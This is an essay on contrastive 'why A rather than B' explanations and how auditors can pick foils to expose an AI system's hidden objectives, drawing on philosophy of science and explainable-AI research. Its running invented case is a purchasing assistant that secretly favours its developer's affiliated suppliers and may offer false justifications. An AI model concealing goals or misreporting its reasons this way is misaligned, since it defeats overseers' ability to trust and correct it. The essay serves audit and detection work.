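# Choosing the foil in contrastive explanations of AI decisions, and whether "why A rather than B" can expose hidden objectives

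## What a contrastive question asks of an AI system

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why A rather than B?", where A is something that happened and B is something that could have happened instead. Philosophers of science developed the idea in the 1970s and early 1980s. It was later taken up in explainable AI, the field that tries to make computer systems' decisions understandable to the people who use or check them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its first listed finding is that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Users of MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could already ask it "Why didn't you do X?", as Miller notes in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018).

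An auditor may ask a contrastive question because they suspect that an AI system is pursuing a goal nobody has declared. Asking why the system chose one option rather than a specific alternative might reveal that goal. Whether it does depends partly on which alternative the auditor picks.

A standard example is the story of the American bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that that's where the money is. *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, a psychological study by Besch and Gerstenberg, opens with this story and explains that the asker wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than not robbing them, while Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. In the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's version, a priest asks the question, which makes the intended contrast clear. That detail comes from *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a post on the philosophy-of-science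 blog Evolving Thoughts, which also calls the story apocryphal. In a 1976 memoir, Sutton himself attributed the line to a reporter with copy to fill. He then gave his own reason, which was that he loved the work and never felt more alive than when he was inside a bank, robbing it. That reason would have answered the priest's question. Both answers may be true of the same robberies, but neither can replace the other because they address different contrasts.

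Most of the literature follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. In the Sutton example, the fact is that he robs banks, and the foil is robbing somewhere else on Sutton's reading and not robbing at all on the priest's. Bas van Fraassen called the full set of alternatives under consideration in a why-question, including the fact, the *contrast class*. For an AI system, the fact is whatever the system did or decided. The contrast class is easy to list for a program that sorts pictures into ten categories, but nearly impossible to list for a language model, which can produce almost any text.

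The *explainee* is the person who asks for and receives the explanation. An *overseer* is an explainee whose job is to check the system, such as an outside auditor or a member of the developer's safety team. Ordinary explainees tend to ask because something surprised them, so their foil is usually what they had expected, and it points to the part of the system they do not understand. An overseer can choose a foil for what the answer might reveal, even if she had no expectation about the decision.

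### Three requests that sound alike

Miller uses the example of an imaginary program that labels pictures of arthropods according to their body parts. Its rules fit in a small table, and the program labels any animal that matches none of the rows "unknown".

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
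| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose the program labels a picture "bee". A user who asks "why a bee?" appears to be asking for everything that went into the label: the legs, the stinger, the number and kind of eyes, the wings. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) calls such an answer "unilateral", because it justifies the decision without comparing it with any alternative. Its example is a system that recommends a treatment because it addresses three of a patient's symptoms, without mentioning that other treatments address some of the same symptoms. The paper argues that most decision-support tools give explanations of this kind.

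"Why a bee rather than a fly?" needs a much shorter answer. The animal has a stinger, which flies lack, and four wings where a fly has two. Legs and eyes drop out, since a fly has the same ones. With a spider as the foil, all five features come back in. (Philosophers have disagreed about the exact rule by which a cause survives the comparison.)

A user could also ask what would have to be different about the picture for the program to call it a fly. The answer is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a changed input that would have made the model give a different output. Without the stinger and two of the wings, the program would label the picture "fly". The contrastive answer cites the same two features, which is probably one reason people confuse the two requests. But the contrastive answer compares the actual picture with what the program requires of a fly, while the counterfactual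 answer describes a different picture. Miller's survey also distinguishes a foil, which is a different outcome, from a counterfactual in the sense used by theorists of causation, which is a case in which some cause is missing.

Buçinca and colleagues note that researchers often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, a complaint also made in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022). *ReasonX* (2026) still uses "contrastive explanation" to mean a data instance similar to the original but with a different predicted outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation. Anyone who reads that a tool gives contrastive explanations therefore has to check which question it answers.

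European law has so far shown most interest in the counterfactual request. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm explained to her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the firm had arrived at her score. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice suggests that it could be appropriate to tell a person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The court adds that the algorithm alone would not be intelligible enough.

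### Two outputs and many

The judges' suggestion suits a case with two outcomes, contract or no contract. A lender's model that uses only two features, income and length of credit history, shows why. If income runs along the bottom of a graph and length of history up the side, every possible applicant is a point. The model refuses applicants toward the lower left and approves those toward the upper right. The line where the decision changes is the model's *decision boundary*, and it slopes downward because a higher income makes up for a shorter history. Real models have far too many features for anyone to draw the boundary, but it is still a surface that divides the inputs with one output from the inputs with another. A counterfactual explanation should change the input as little as possible, so for a refused applicant it is the shortest step across the boundary.

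When a system can only refuse or approve, any change that ends a refusal produces an approval, and whatever counts against refusing counts for approving. The questions "Why refusal rather than approval?" and "What change would have brought approval?" therefore involve the same decision boundary and mostly the same features. The answers can still differ, because an applicant can cross the boundary with a higher income alone. A counterfactual explanation may then mention only income, even though her short credit history also counted against her.

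If the lender adds a third outcome, referral to a human loan officer, for applicants in a band between refusal and approval, the shortest step out of refusal ends in that band. A refused applicant who asked why the model had not approved her would then learn how to get a referral rather than an approval. Buçinca and colleagues make the general point that the two kinds of explanation are distinct when there are many classes, and that the distinction blurs when there are two. The mismatch is greater in the arthropod program, where changing any single feature of the bee, such as a wing, changes the label to "unknown". The smallest change that removes the label "bee" therefore does not produce the label "fly".

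Engineers can fix part of this by requiring a changed input whose output is specifically B (they call B the target class). The answer then concerns the right alternative, but it still describes an imaginary applicant, while "Why A rather than B?" is about the actual one. Which imaginary applicant counts as nearest also depends on how the engineer measures distance, for example on how much income to treat as equal to a year of credit history.

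### A purchasing assistant with a favourite

An invented case illustrates what an overseer would want from these questions. A company uses an AI purchasing assistant that reads offers from several suppliers and recommends one. The company has told it to weigh price and quality. Those are its *declared criteria*, the considerations that a system is supposed to use or says it uses. But the assistant also favours suppliers affiliated with its developer, and when asked what it takes into account, it mentions only price and quality.

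The favouritism is a *hidden objective*, meaning a goal that affects a model's choices, is not among its declared criteria, and is not revealed in its answers when someone asks. The developer might have trained the preference in on purpose, but training examples in which affiliated suppliers happened to win most of the orders could have much the same effect. People who audit language models use this term. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of tests for auditing methods, cites a 2025 paper by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

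Suppose the assistant recommends an affiliated supplier, A. The company's auditor asks "why A?" and reads that the price is fair and the quality good. This may well be true, but it doesn't help her. She could instead ask for a counterfactual, a change to A's offer that would have lost it the order. The answer would probably be a higher price. But the order would then have gone to the supplier that came second, so if the auditor is interested in supplier B, which came third, she has learned little about B. To ask about B, she has to name it in the question, as in "why A rather than B?"

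If the auditor plots offers on a sheet of paper by price and quality alone, and the assistant favours affiliated suppliers, two offers can land on the same point and yet fare differently because only one comes from an affiliated supplier. No single line on the sheet can then reproduce the assistant's choices. The auditor will see that affiliation is the missing feature only if she compares offers that differ in it.

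So an auditor who asks a contrastive question needs to choose a foil that would expose the objective. If B is more expensive than A and worse, price and quality justify the recommendation, and the auditor can't object to an answer that cites only those. If B is unaffiliated and at least as good as A on both price and quality, the declared criteria cannot explain the choice, so the system has to cite another reason or give a false answer.

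Because of that last possibility, the audit also needs an answer that can be trusted. The assistant might reply that A has a better delivery record, whether or not delivery affected its choice. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows why a decision is good but may not describe how the system reached it. He warns that an explainer trying to win trust may do better with a convincing reason than with the true one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines *faithfulness* in the usual way, as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process, and argues that the usual ways of securing it are incomplete.

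Jacovi and Goldberg's test case is a type of text classifier in two parts. The first part highlights some of the words, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. The highlights can still hide the real reason for a decision behind a sensible one, even though the second part receives nothing else. In a made-up film review, for example, the first part could reach a verdict because the film is about Iran, then highlight "disappointed", which would lead the second part to the same verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg also trained a separate program to guess a classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. On news stories in four categories, it was right 41.4% of the time for one of the classifiers, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They note that this does not prove that the classifier itself used the positions. It does mean that highlights can carry information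 that readers would not think to look for.

The Austrian credit case ran into the same difficulty. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the customer's data, the formula and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's account of the proceedings, the list would let the customer check whether the explanation was accurate.

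How much an overseer can check depends on her access to the system. With *black-box* access she can give the system inputs and observe its outputs, so she can ask the purchasing assistant a question, or change an offer and see whether the recommendation changes. With *white-box* access she can also examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input), and look there for what made it choose A rather than B. *Grey-box* access is between the two. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes it as having the logs, the prompts in force and the records of an agent's actions, but not the model's weights or training data. A company that runs a purchasing assistant on somebody else's model would often have this kind of access.

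Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access allows far more scrutiny, as does access to training data and documentation. In the purchasing case, the training data and documentation might simply show how the affiliated suppliers got their advantage. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion. For anything more, the purchasing company's auditor would have to ask the firm whose affiliates are winning the orders.

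## How the foil decides which causes count as the explanation

Any event has far more causes than an explanation of it mentions. A peasant may attribute a famine in India to drought, while a member of the World Health Organization attributes it to the government's failure to keep food reserves. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, takes this example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré and argues that the two people are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine occurred in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

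The purchasing assistant's recommendation may likewise have two causes, price and affiliation. An auditor who names another supplier as the foil needs to know which of these causes a correct answer must mention. Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding this, but the rules lead to different answers in some simple cases.

### Van Fraassen's three-part question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a *topic* (his word for the fact), a contrast class, and a *relevance relation*, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants. Its wording seldom settles the contrast class or the relevance relation, so people have to infer them from the context.

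His example is a warped conductor in a power station. Someone who asks why it warped may be comparing it with the other conductors, which did not warp, or with the possibility that it had kept its shape. The asker may want the events that led to the warping, such as somebody closing a switch. If everyone knows those events already, the asker probably wants the standing conditions that let them have this effect, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. Or the asker may want to know what function the warping serves.

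On van Fraassen's account, a why-question is a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ of fact, contrast class and relevance relation. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives it claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is the kind of reason R specifies. The word "because" adds nothing to these four claims. Van Fraassen got up at seven one morning because the milkman's clatter woke him. That answers someone who wants a cause, but the right reply to someone who wants a motive is that there was no reason, really, and that he got up from force of habit.

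The relevance relation, which is the kind of reason a question asks for, matters as much to an auditor as the foil. The assistant may take "why A rather than B?" as a request for a justification and reply truthfully that A is cheaper, even if that isn't why it chose A. The auditor can reduce this risk by saying which kind of reason she wants.

A question also has *presuppositions*, which are the claims that all of its direct answers imply. A why-question presupposes that the fact is true, that everything else in the contrast class is false, and that at least one reason of the relevant kind is true. A *corrective answer* denies a presupposition. If someone asks whether you wore the black hat or the white one yesterday, "neither" is a corrective answer. If the purchasing assistant had split the order between A and B, every direct answer to "why A rather than B?" would be false, even if what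 it said about A's price was accurate, and the assistant should correct the question.

Real corrections can be less tidy, rejecting part of a question and answering a related one. Khalifa's *Contrastive explanations as social accounts* discusses the astronomers who objected that if the Earth moved, as Copernicus held, the stars should appear to shift, and who asked why the stars were fixed instead. Copernicus replied that the stars only appeared fixed, because they were much farther away than people had supposed.

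Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is given what the people in the conversation already accept, how far it favours the fact over the other members of the contrast class, and how it compares with other possible answers. Judging whether an answer favours the fact requires setting aside the knowledge that the fact occurred, because otherwise the fact already has probability 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about which background knowledge should remain.

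A good answer can even make the fact less probable. Van Fraassen imagines a thousand alternatives, ten of which, including the fact, have a probability of 9.9% each. An answer lowers the fact's probability to 9% but leaves every other alternative with less than 0.1%. The answer favours the fact because the fact is now far more probable than any other alternative. A relevant answer does not always favour the fact. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, spraying a plant with defoliant is relevant to whether it is alive, but does not favour its being alive.

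Comparing answers matters whenever an overseer suspects bias. Suppose a university admits women at a lower rate than men because women tend to apply to the departments that reject most applicants. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. Janet applied in history and was turned down. Her being a woman seems to make that outcome more likely, but her sex is irrelevant to her chances once we know which department she applied to, so "because she applied in history" is the better answer. Similarly, an auditor who finds that affiliated suppliers win unusually often would have to rule out, for instance, that they mostly bid for orders with few competitors.

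### Can anything explain anything?

Van Fraassen's definition lets the relevance relation R be any relation at all. Kitcher and Salmon (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, first published in 1987, object that almost anything could then explain almost anything. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the foils are the other dates of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the planets' positions that day would count as the explanation.

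Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that this objection misreads van Fraassen, a point they credit to Alan Richardson. Van Fraassen wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and let context choose only among the scientifically relevant factors. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy without grading any answer to it. Kitcher and Salmon quote the passage, but according to Lloyd and Anderson they treat it as a rule for grading answers and overlook that it also gives grounds for rejecting questions.

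Kitcher and Salmon anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that if van Fraassen restricts R, he has to grant that theories can have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people observe, which his philosophy of science denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can only decide which relations are objective by using the theories they accept. That seems right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out, this answer makes a scientific explanation whatever counts as one under current science, which doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but dispute whether it explains something.

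Khalifa also wants a broad theory of explanation, but requires that an explanation would survive the objections of a community of inquirers that takes criticism seriously and judges by public standards. Without this requirement, an explanation could succeed just by satisfying the person who asked for it, so an astrologer's explanation would succeed whenever it satisfied another astrologer.

An overseer of an AI system is in an easier position than a philosopher of science because she can fix R as "influenced this output". Whether affiliation influenced a recommendation is a question about one system, and in principle she can test it by changing the affiliation. The objection still gives her a reason to fix R herself, because a system free to choose R can always find something true to cite.

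Van Fraassen's best-known example bears on objectives. The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow, but calculating the height from the shadow doesn't normally explain the height. In his story, a housemaid says the owner built the tower so high because he had vowed its shadow would cover the terrace every evening. Van Fraassen concludes that in this context the shadow explains the height. According to the Encyclopedia, Kitcher and Salmon respond that what explains the height is the owner's desire for such a shadow. Their reading is more useful to an auditor, who is looking for the desire or its equivalent in a machine.

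### Three rules for "P rather than Q"

In 1988 Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton considers the method this suggests, which is to explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. He tests it by asking why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. The second step fails because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too. But the question still has a good answer, which is that only Smith had syphilis.

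The two-step method also fails when P does rule out Q. Johnson won a race against Christie and Williams. His win ruled out a win by either of them, so by this method any explanation of why he won rather than Christie would also explain why he won rather than Williams. But if Johnson and Williams took steroids and Christie did not, the steroids explain why Johnson beat Christie but not why he beat Williams.

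Other defenders of Temple's idea drop the claim about exclusion and explain P and not-Q separately. Lipton has another example against them, which Gijsbers (2011) discusses in *Explanation and determination*. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went out at all, so it explains the contrast without explaining the fact. John Carroll, who defends the reduction, maintains that the preference does explain why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers replies by imagining someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more. This person also prefers contemporary plays, but it would be bizarre to give that preference as their reason for going to the theatre.

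Gijsbers argues that a contrastive question lets the answerer take "either P or Q" as given. Miller makes a related point with the arthropod program. Someone who knows only that the animal has four wings cannot say everything that made the program output "bee", but can say why it did not output "fly". Christopher Hitchcock builds the "either P or Q" assumption into his own reduction of contrastive questions to non-contrastive ones, in which the question means "why P, given that either P or Q?" Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, considers this the most promising of the reductions but doubts that a question restricted this way is still non-contrastive.

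David Lewis kept the contrast and proposed answering "why P rather than Q?" by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. For example, he visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. His wish to be among good friends was also a cause of the visit, but it does not explain the contrast, because he had good friends in Oxford too and the wish would also have been a cause of his going there.

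This rule admits too many causes. If Jones had syphilis as well, Smith's syphilis would no longer explain why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, but it would still pass the rule because it would never have caused paresis in Jones. Likewise, if both Oxford and Monash had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would pass without explaining why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton considers repairing the rule by applying it to types of cause, so that the test is whether *an* invitation would have been a cause of Lewis's going to Oxford. This version excludes too much. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford even when only Monash invited him, so the good explanation fails along with the bad one.

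Lipton's second objection concerns what would have happened if Lewis had gone to Oxford. Lewis held elsewhere that if the present had been different, the past would have stayed the same up to a last-minute "miracle". On that view, he would have behaved just as if he were going to Monash and then somehow found himself in Oxford. It is hard to tell whether his friends or his invitation would have been a cause of his being there.

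Lipton's own rule, the *difference condition*, is that an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of not-Q. It resembles John Stuart Mill's experimental method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurred with a similar case where it did not. The table applies Lewis's and Lipton's rules to the test cases.

| Cause offered | Does it explain the contrast? | Lewis's rule | Lipton's condition |
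| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith had syphilis and Jones did not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smith had syphilis and so did Jones | No | Yes | No |
| Monash invited Lewis and Oxford did not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash and Oxford both invited Lewis | No | Yes | No |
| Lewis had good friends in both places | No | No | No |
| Mercury rose rather than fell because the temperature rose | Yes | Yes | No clear verdict |

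The last row is one of five problems that Lipton leaves open. Smith and Jones have two actual medical histories to compare, but there is no second thermometer whose temperature failed to rise. A particle that a field deflects from a straight path raises the same problem. The condition is easy to apply only when the comparison has two actual instances. The purchasing assistant's case does, since supplier B made a real offer that the auditor can compare with A's. A program that has labelled one picture is more like the thermometer.

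Two of the other problems concern what "corresponding" means. Cambridge did not invite Lewis either, but that is irrelevant to why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton thinks it is usually clear in practice which absence counts, but admits that he has no principle for deciding. He also does not settle how broadly a cause can be described when looking for its counterpart. A fourth question is whether the counterpart's absence is enough, or whether the counterpart must also be something that would have caused Q.

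The fifth problem is the most serious for an audit. Real cases almost always differ in several ways, and Lipton does not say what an explanation must then include, whether the differences favor the same outcome or opposing ones. Suppose supplier A is cheaper than B and also affiliated, and either advantage alone would have won it the order. An answer that mentions only the price cites a genuine difference, but the difference condition as it stands cannot be used to tell whether that answer is complete.

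### What a well-matched foil holds fixed

According to Lipton, people use foils because asking only what made the difference between P and its absence is usually too vague. Johnson might have failed to win because he had trained less, or because any of the other runners was fitter. Specifying that Christie won instead narrows the possibilities. A foil also holds fixed whatever it has in common with the fact. If the foil for this year's famine is a country that had a drought but no famine, the explanation has to be something other than the drought.

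The asker does not need to know which features A and the foil share. An auditor who compares A with a closely similar supplier controls for every feature the two share, including features she would never have thought to list. The method depends on how closely the suppliers match, and offers that look alike on paper may differ in something she has not noticed.

Foils are useful for repairs too. If a car is belching black smoke, a complete list of the causes will include many things the engine needs to run at all. A mechanic wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

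### Miller's definition for computer systems

Miller restates the difference condition for *structural causal models*. These consist of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, a function that computes its value. In the arthropod program, the variables include the five features and the label, and the table of body parts is the function that computes the label.

Miller starts from a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of values is an *actual cause* of an output if (1) the values and the output both occurred, (2) changing the values, perhaps while holding certain other variables at their actual values, would have prevented the output, and (3) no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions. By this definition, each of the bee's five features is a cause of the label "bee", because changing any one of them changes the label to "unknown".

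A *contrastive cause* is then a pair of settings of the same variables. One setting is what the variables actually were, and the other is what they would have been in a case where the foil occurred. Miller gives five conditions:

1. The actual values are a cause of the fact, or part of one.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other values are a cause of the foil, or part of one.
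4. The two settings have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth, Lipton's idea, leaves only the stinger and the wings in the answer to "why a bee rather than a fly?" Miller then proves that if one takes a complete set of mutually consistent contrastive causes and replaces their actual values with the foil's, the fact ceases to hold and the foil comes true.

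This definition deals with several of Lipton's problems, at least for systems of this kind. The corresponding event is a different value of the same variable. The foil needs no actual instance, because the model supplies a hypothetical one. If there are several differences, the fifth condition requires the explanation to include them all. The first condition also accepts parts of a cause, so affiliation would belong in the answer even if A's price alone would have won the order. The definition does not measure how much each difference mattered. Miller also covers impossible foils. A user who asks why the program output "bee" rather than "scorpion" should learn that the program has no "scorpion" label, much as in a corrective answer.

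The definition assumes the explainer already knows the causal model. For a trained neural network, somebody has to choose the variables and work out how they affect one another. If that person leaves out affiliation, it cannot appear in the explanation, whichever foil is chosen.

Miller distinguishes between *counterfactual* and *bi-factual* contrastive questions ("alternative" and "congruent" in one version of his paper). A counterfactual question is about why the system output A in one situation when it could have output B. A bi-factual question is about two situations that both occurred, and why the system output A in one and B in the other. The inputs may differ between the two situations, or the system may, for example because its developer has retrained it on new data. An overseer could ask why the purchasing assistant chose A after an update when the previous version chose B from the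 same offers.

The distinction also helps with the case of Smith and Jones, which Gijsbers argues contains two explanations: why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it, and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. Both use the same generalisation about syphilis. Temple's supporters were right that such a question splits in two, but wrong to suppose that every "rather than" question does. Miller adds that one can sensibly ask a bi-factual question about two situations with the same outcome, which "rather than" could not express. For example, an auditor might want to know why the recommendation stayed the same after the winning supplier raised its price.

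### Is every explanation contrastive?

Van Fraassen, Garfinkel and Khalifa all hold that explanations are contrastive even when nobody mentions a foil. Shan presents their main argument with a sample of copper that burned green. Someone who asks why may be wondering why it was green rather than yellow, why it burned at all, or why this sample burned and others did not. As in the Sutton story, each question needs a different answer, so until one knows which is meant there is nothing definite to explain. (How listeners guess the foil is a matter for psychology.)

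Paul Markwick, following Paul Humphreys, objects that a person might just want to know why the flame was green, without having any other colour in mind. A contrastivist can reply that the question is why it was green rather than not green. Gijsbers gave this reply in 2011, arguing that it lets one theory cover every case and that the added foil does no harm, since it lets the answerer assume only "P or not P", which is a logical truth anyway. Michael Strevens thinks this reply undermines contrastivism. He argues that explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, while explaining P does not.

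In 2018 Gijsbers proposed a reconciliation. As Shan reports it, a non-contrastive explanation is a full explanation, which would answer every possible contrastive question about the fact, and each contrastive explanation is a part of it. Gijsbers concedes that nobody ever gives a full explanation. Shan objects that the category of non-contrastive explanation is then empty, and that real explanations usually involve several contrasts at once, so the distinction may not be worth keeping. Shan concludes that neither side has won the older dispute. Even if people can rewrite every contrastive explanation in non-contrastive form, that doesn't make the non-contrastive form more basic, since the rewriting may also work in the other direction.

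Some contrasts also have explanations that cite no cause. Khalifa borrows an example from Lipton in which someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air and freezes the scene as they tumble. More of the sticks are close to horizontal than close to vertical, because a stick can be horizontal in many directions and vertical in only two. This explanation is geometrical rather than causal, so Lipton's difference condition does not cover it.

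An overseer does not need to settle whether all explanation is contrastive to benefit from Gijsbers's picture of parts and wholes. On that picture, an answer can be true, and complete for the foil she named, but omit the cause she is looking for because that cause belongs to the answer for a different foil.

### Causes that drop out

The better accounts agree that a cause shared by fact and foil does not explain why one occurred rather than the other. On van Fraassen's grading, a reason that supports B as much as A does not favour A. Lipton's condition excludes a cause that has a counterpart in the foil's case, and Miller's fourth condition excludes values that appear in both settings. The Big Bang, as Khalifa notes, is in the causal history of Smith's paresis, but it is equally in the history of Jones's good health. Where a model gives each option a numerical score, subtracting one score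 from the other cancels the part they share.

A correct answer has to describe both sides of the contrast, at least implicitly. Gijsbers argues that explanations have the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". To explain why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize, we have to say that her essay was better than his. Saying only that hers was good isn't enough, because his may have been good too. Likewise, a purchasing assistant that answers "because A's quality is high" hasn't said why it passed over B.

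A shared circumstance can still matter if it affects the two sides differently. Lipton's runners all raced at high altitude. If Johnson does especially well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude can help explain why Johnson beat Christie. It cannot explain why Johnson beat Williams if Williams is also an altitude specialist. Similarly, a hidden objective such as the assistant's preference for affiliated suppliers is present whichever offer the assistant is considering, but it makes a difference only when one supplier is affiliated and the other is not.

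If suppliers A and B are both affiliated and the assistant favours them equally, affiliation is not part of a correct answer to "why A rather than B?", even if neither supplier would have been a serious contender for the order without its affiliation. The assistant could cite A's lower price, and the auditor would have no grounds to call that answer false or incomplete.

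## How people and language models guess an unstated foil

If the auditor asks only "why A?", the purchasing assistant has to choose the foil, and it could pick another affiliated supplier. People often leave foils unstated and still usually get a useful answer, so listeners must be able to guess which foil the asker meant.

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991) that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". On the standard account, which Miller shares, the foil is whatever the surprised asker had expected.

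Miller's example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open it. Miller says people are good at inferring the foil, for example from the asker's language and tone. Someone who stresses the name "Elizabeth" is probably comparing her with other people.

A typed question doesn't convey spoken stress, so Miller concludes that a computer system receiving one must either get the foil from the user, which may be difficult or even infeasible, or infer it. He suggests inferring it from what would have been normal in the situation, or from the user's gaze and gestures. Following Lipton, he objects to reading "why A?" as "why A rather than not A?" because answering that amounts to listing all the causes of A.

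Some designers still use the negation as the foil. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses not driving down road A as the foil for "why did the vehicle drive down road A?" It then paraphrases this foil as taking a different route, and explains that road A saved time. The paraphrase is narrower than the negation, which also covers a vehicle that stays parked. The question became answerable only after this narrowing, because saving time doesn't explain why the vehicle went anywhere.

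Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber, among others, doubt that every why-question has a foil. In their view, "plain fact" questions have none. People ask these out of curiosity, and the answer should give an unbroken chain of causes. The other why-questions compare two properties of one object, two objects, or one object at two times. An auditor who asks "why A?" may therefore want to know why the assistant chose A rather than B, why it chose A when another company's assistant chose B, or why it chose A this month after choosing B last month.

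Listeners also take into account what the asker already knows. In the experiments in *Attribution in conversational context*, speakers tended to cite the condition the enquirer didn't know about, and they explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the enquirer knew. This is helpful in ordinary conversation, but it gives the purchasing assistant an innocent-looking reason to omit affiliation, which is that the auditor presumably knew about it.

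### What could have happened instead

In 2026 Besch and Gerstenberg tested which cues people use to guess an unstated foil from text alone. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five scenarios, and divided 200 US adults into four groups of about 50. In one scenario Sally opens a window, and somebody asks why. The first group had to say what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank, why open the window rather than not open it, or why open the window rather than turn on the air conditioning. The researchers told each participant in this group to assume that the questioner knew as much about the situation as the participant did.

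The other three groups did not see the question. They judged the same three alternatives, and each group's task corresponded to one theory of how people find the foil:

- **Prior expectation.** Participants read the story without its ending and said what could happen next.
- **Closeness.** Participants learned that Sally had opened the window and said which alternative was closest to that. Earlier research had found that people consider an imagined alternative more plausible if it resembles the actual world.
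- **Hindsight expectation.** Participants learned that Sally had opened the window and said what could have happened instead.

Besch and Gerstenberg then compared the groups' percentages across all 45 alternatives, three per vignette. The share of people who chose an alternative as the foil correlated .58 with prior expectation, .62 with closeness and .82 with hindsight expectation. Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, about twice as much as either of the others. Adding the other two raised this only to 72%.

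A further analysis used each group's answers to predict the individual foil choices. Hindsight expectation did far better than treating the three alternatives as equally likely, and closeness did somewhat better. Prior expectation did worse than this baseline, which counts against the simplest version of the standard account, since that version implies prior expectation should predict best.

One version of the window story shows how the two kinds of expectation can differ. Only Frank wants cooler air, the air outside is hotter than inside, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before the ending, a reader might expect Sally to turn on the air conditioning or leave the window alone, or perhaps expect Frank to do something. Once the reader knows that Sally opened the window, it seems that she wanted to cool the room after all, for her own sake or as a favour to Frank. Her method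 is now the puzzling part, so turning on the air conditioning becomes the most likely foil.

On this view, the foil is still related to surprise, but the listener works out what was surprising after learning the outcome. The question helps because it shows what happened and that someone found it worth asking about.

I would expect the size of the effect to shrink with a different design.

The questions "What could have happened instead?" and "rather than what?" are so similar that two groups answering them would tend to agree even if the theory were wrong. Hindsight and prior expectation also correlated at .86, so their effects are hard to separate. No real person had asked about Sally, so the experiment measures how listeners guess but not how often they guess right. Participants also chose from a fixed list, whereas a listener in conversation has to think of the alternatives.

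### Language models on the same vignettes

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models. Each model answered every question 50 times, giving only the letter of its choice. For each model, the table shows the number of vignettes in which its most frequent foil matched the most frequent human one, and the share of variation in its foil choices accounted for by its own hindsight judgments.

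| | Vignettes matching the most common human foil | Variation accounted for by hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 15 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 6 of 15 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 15 | 3% |

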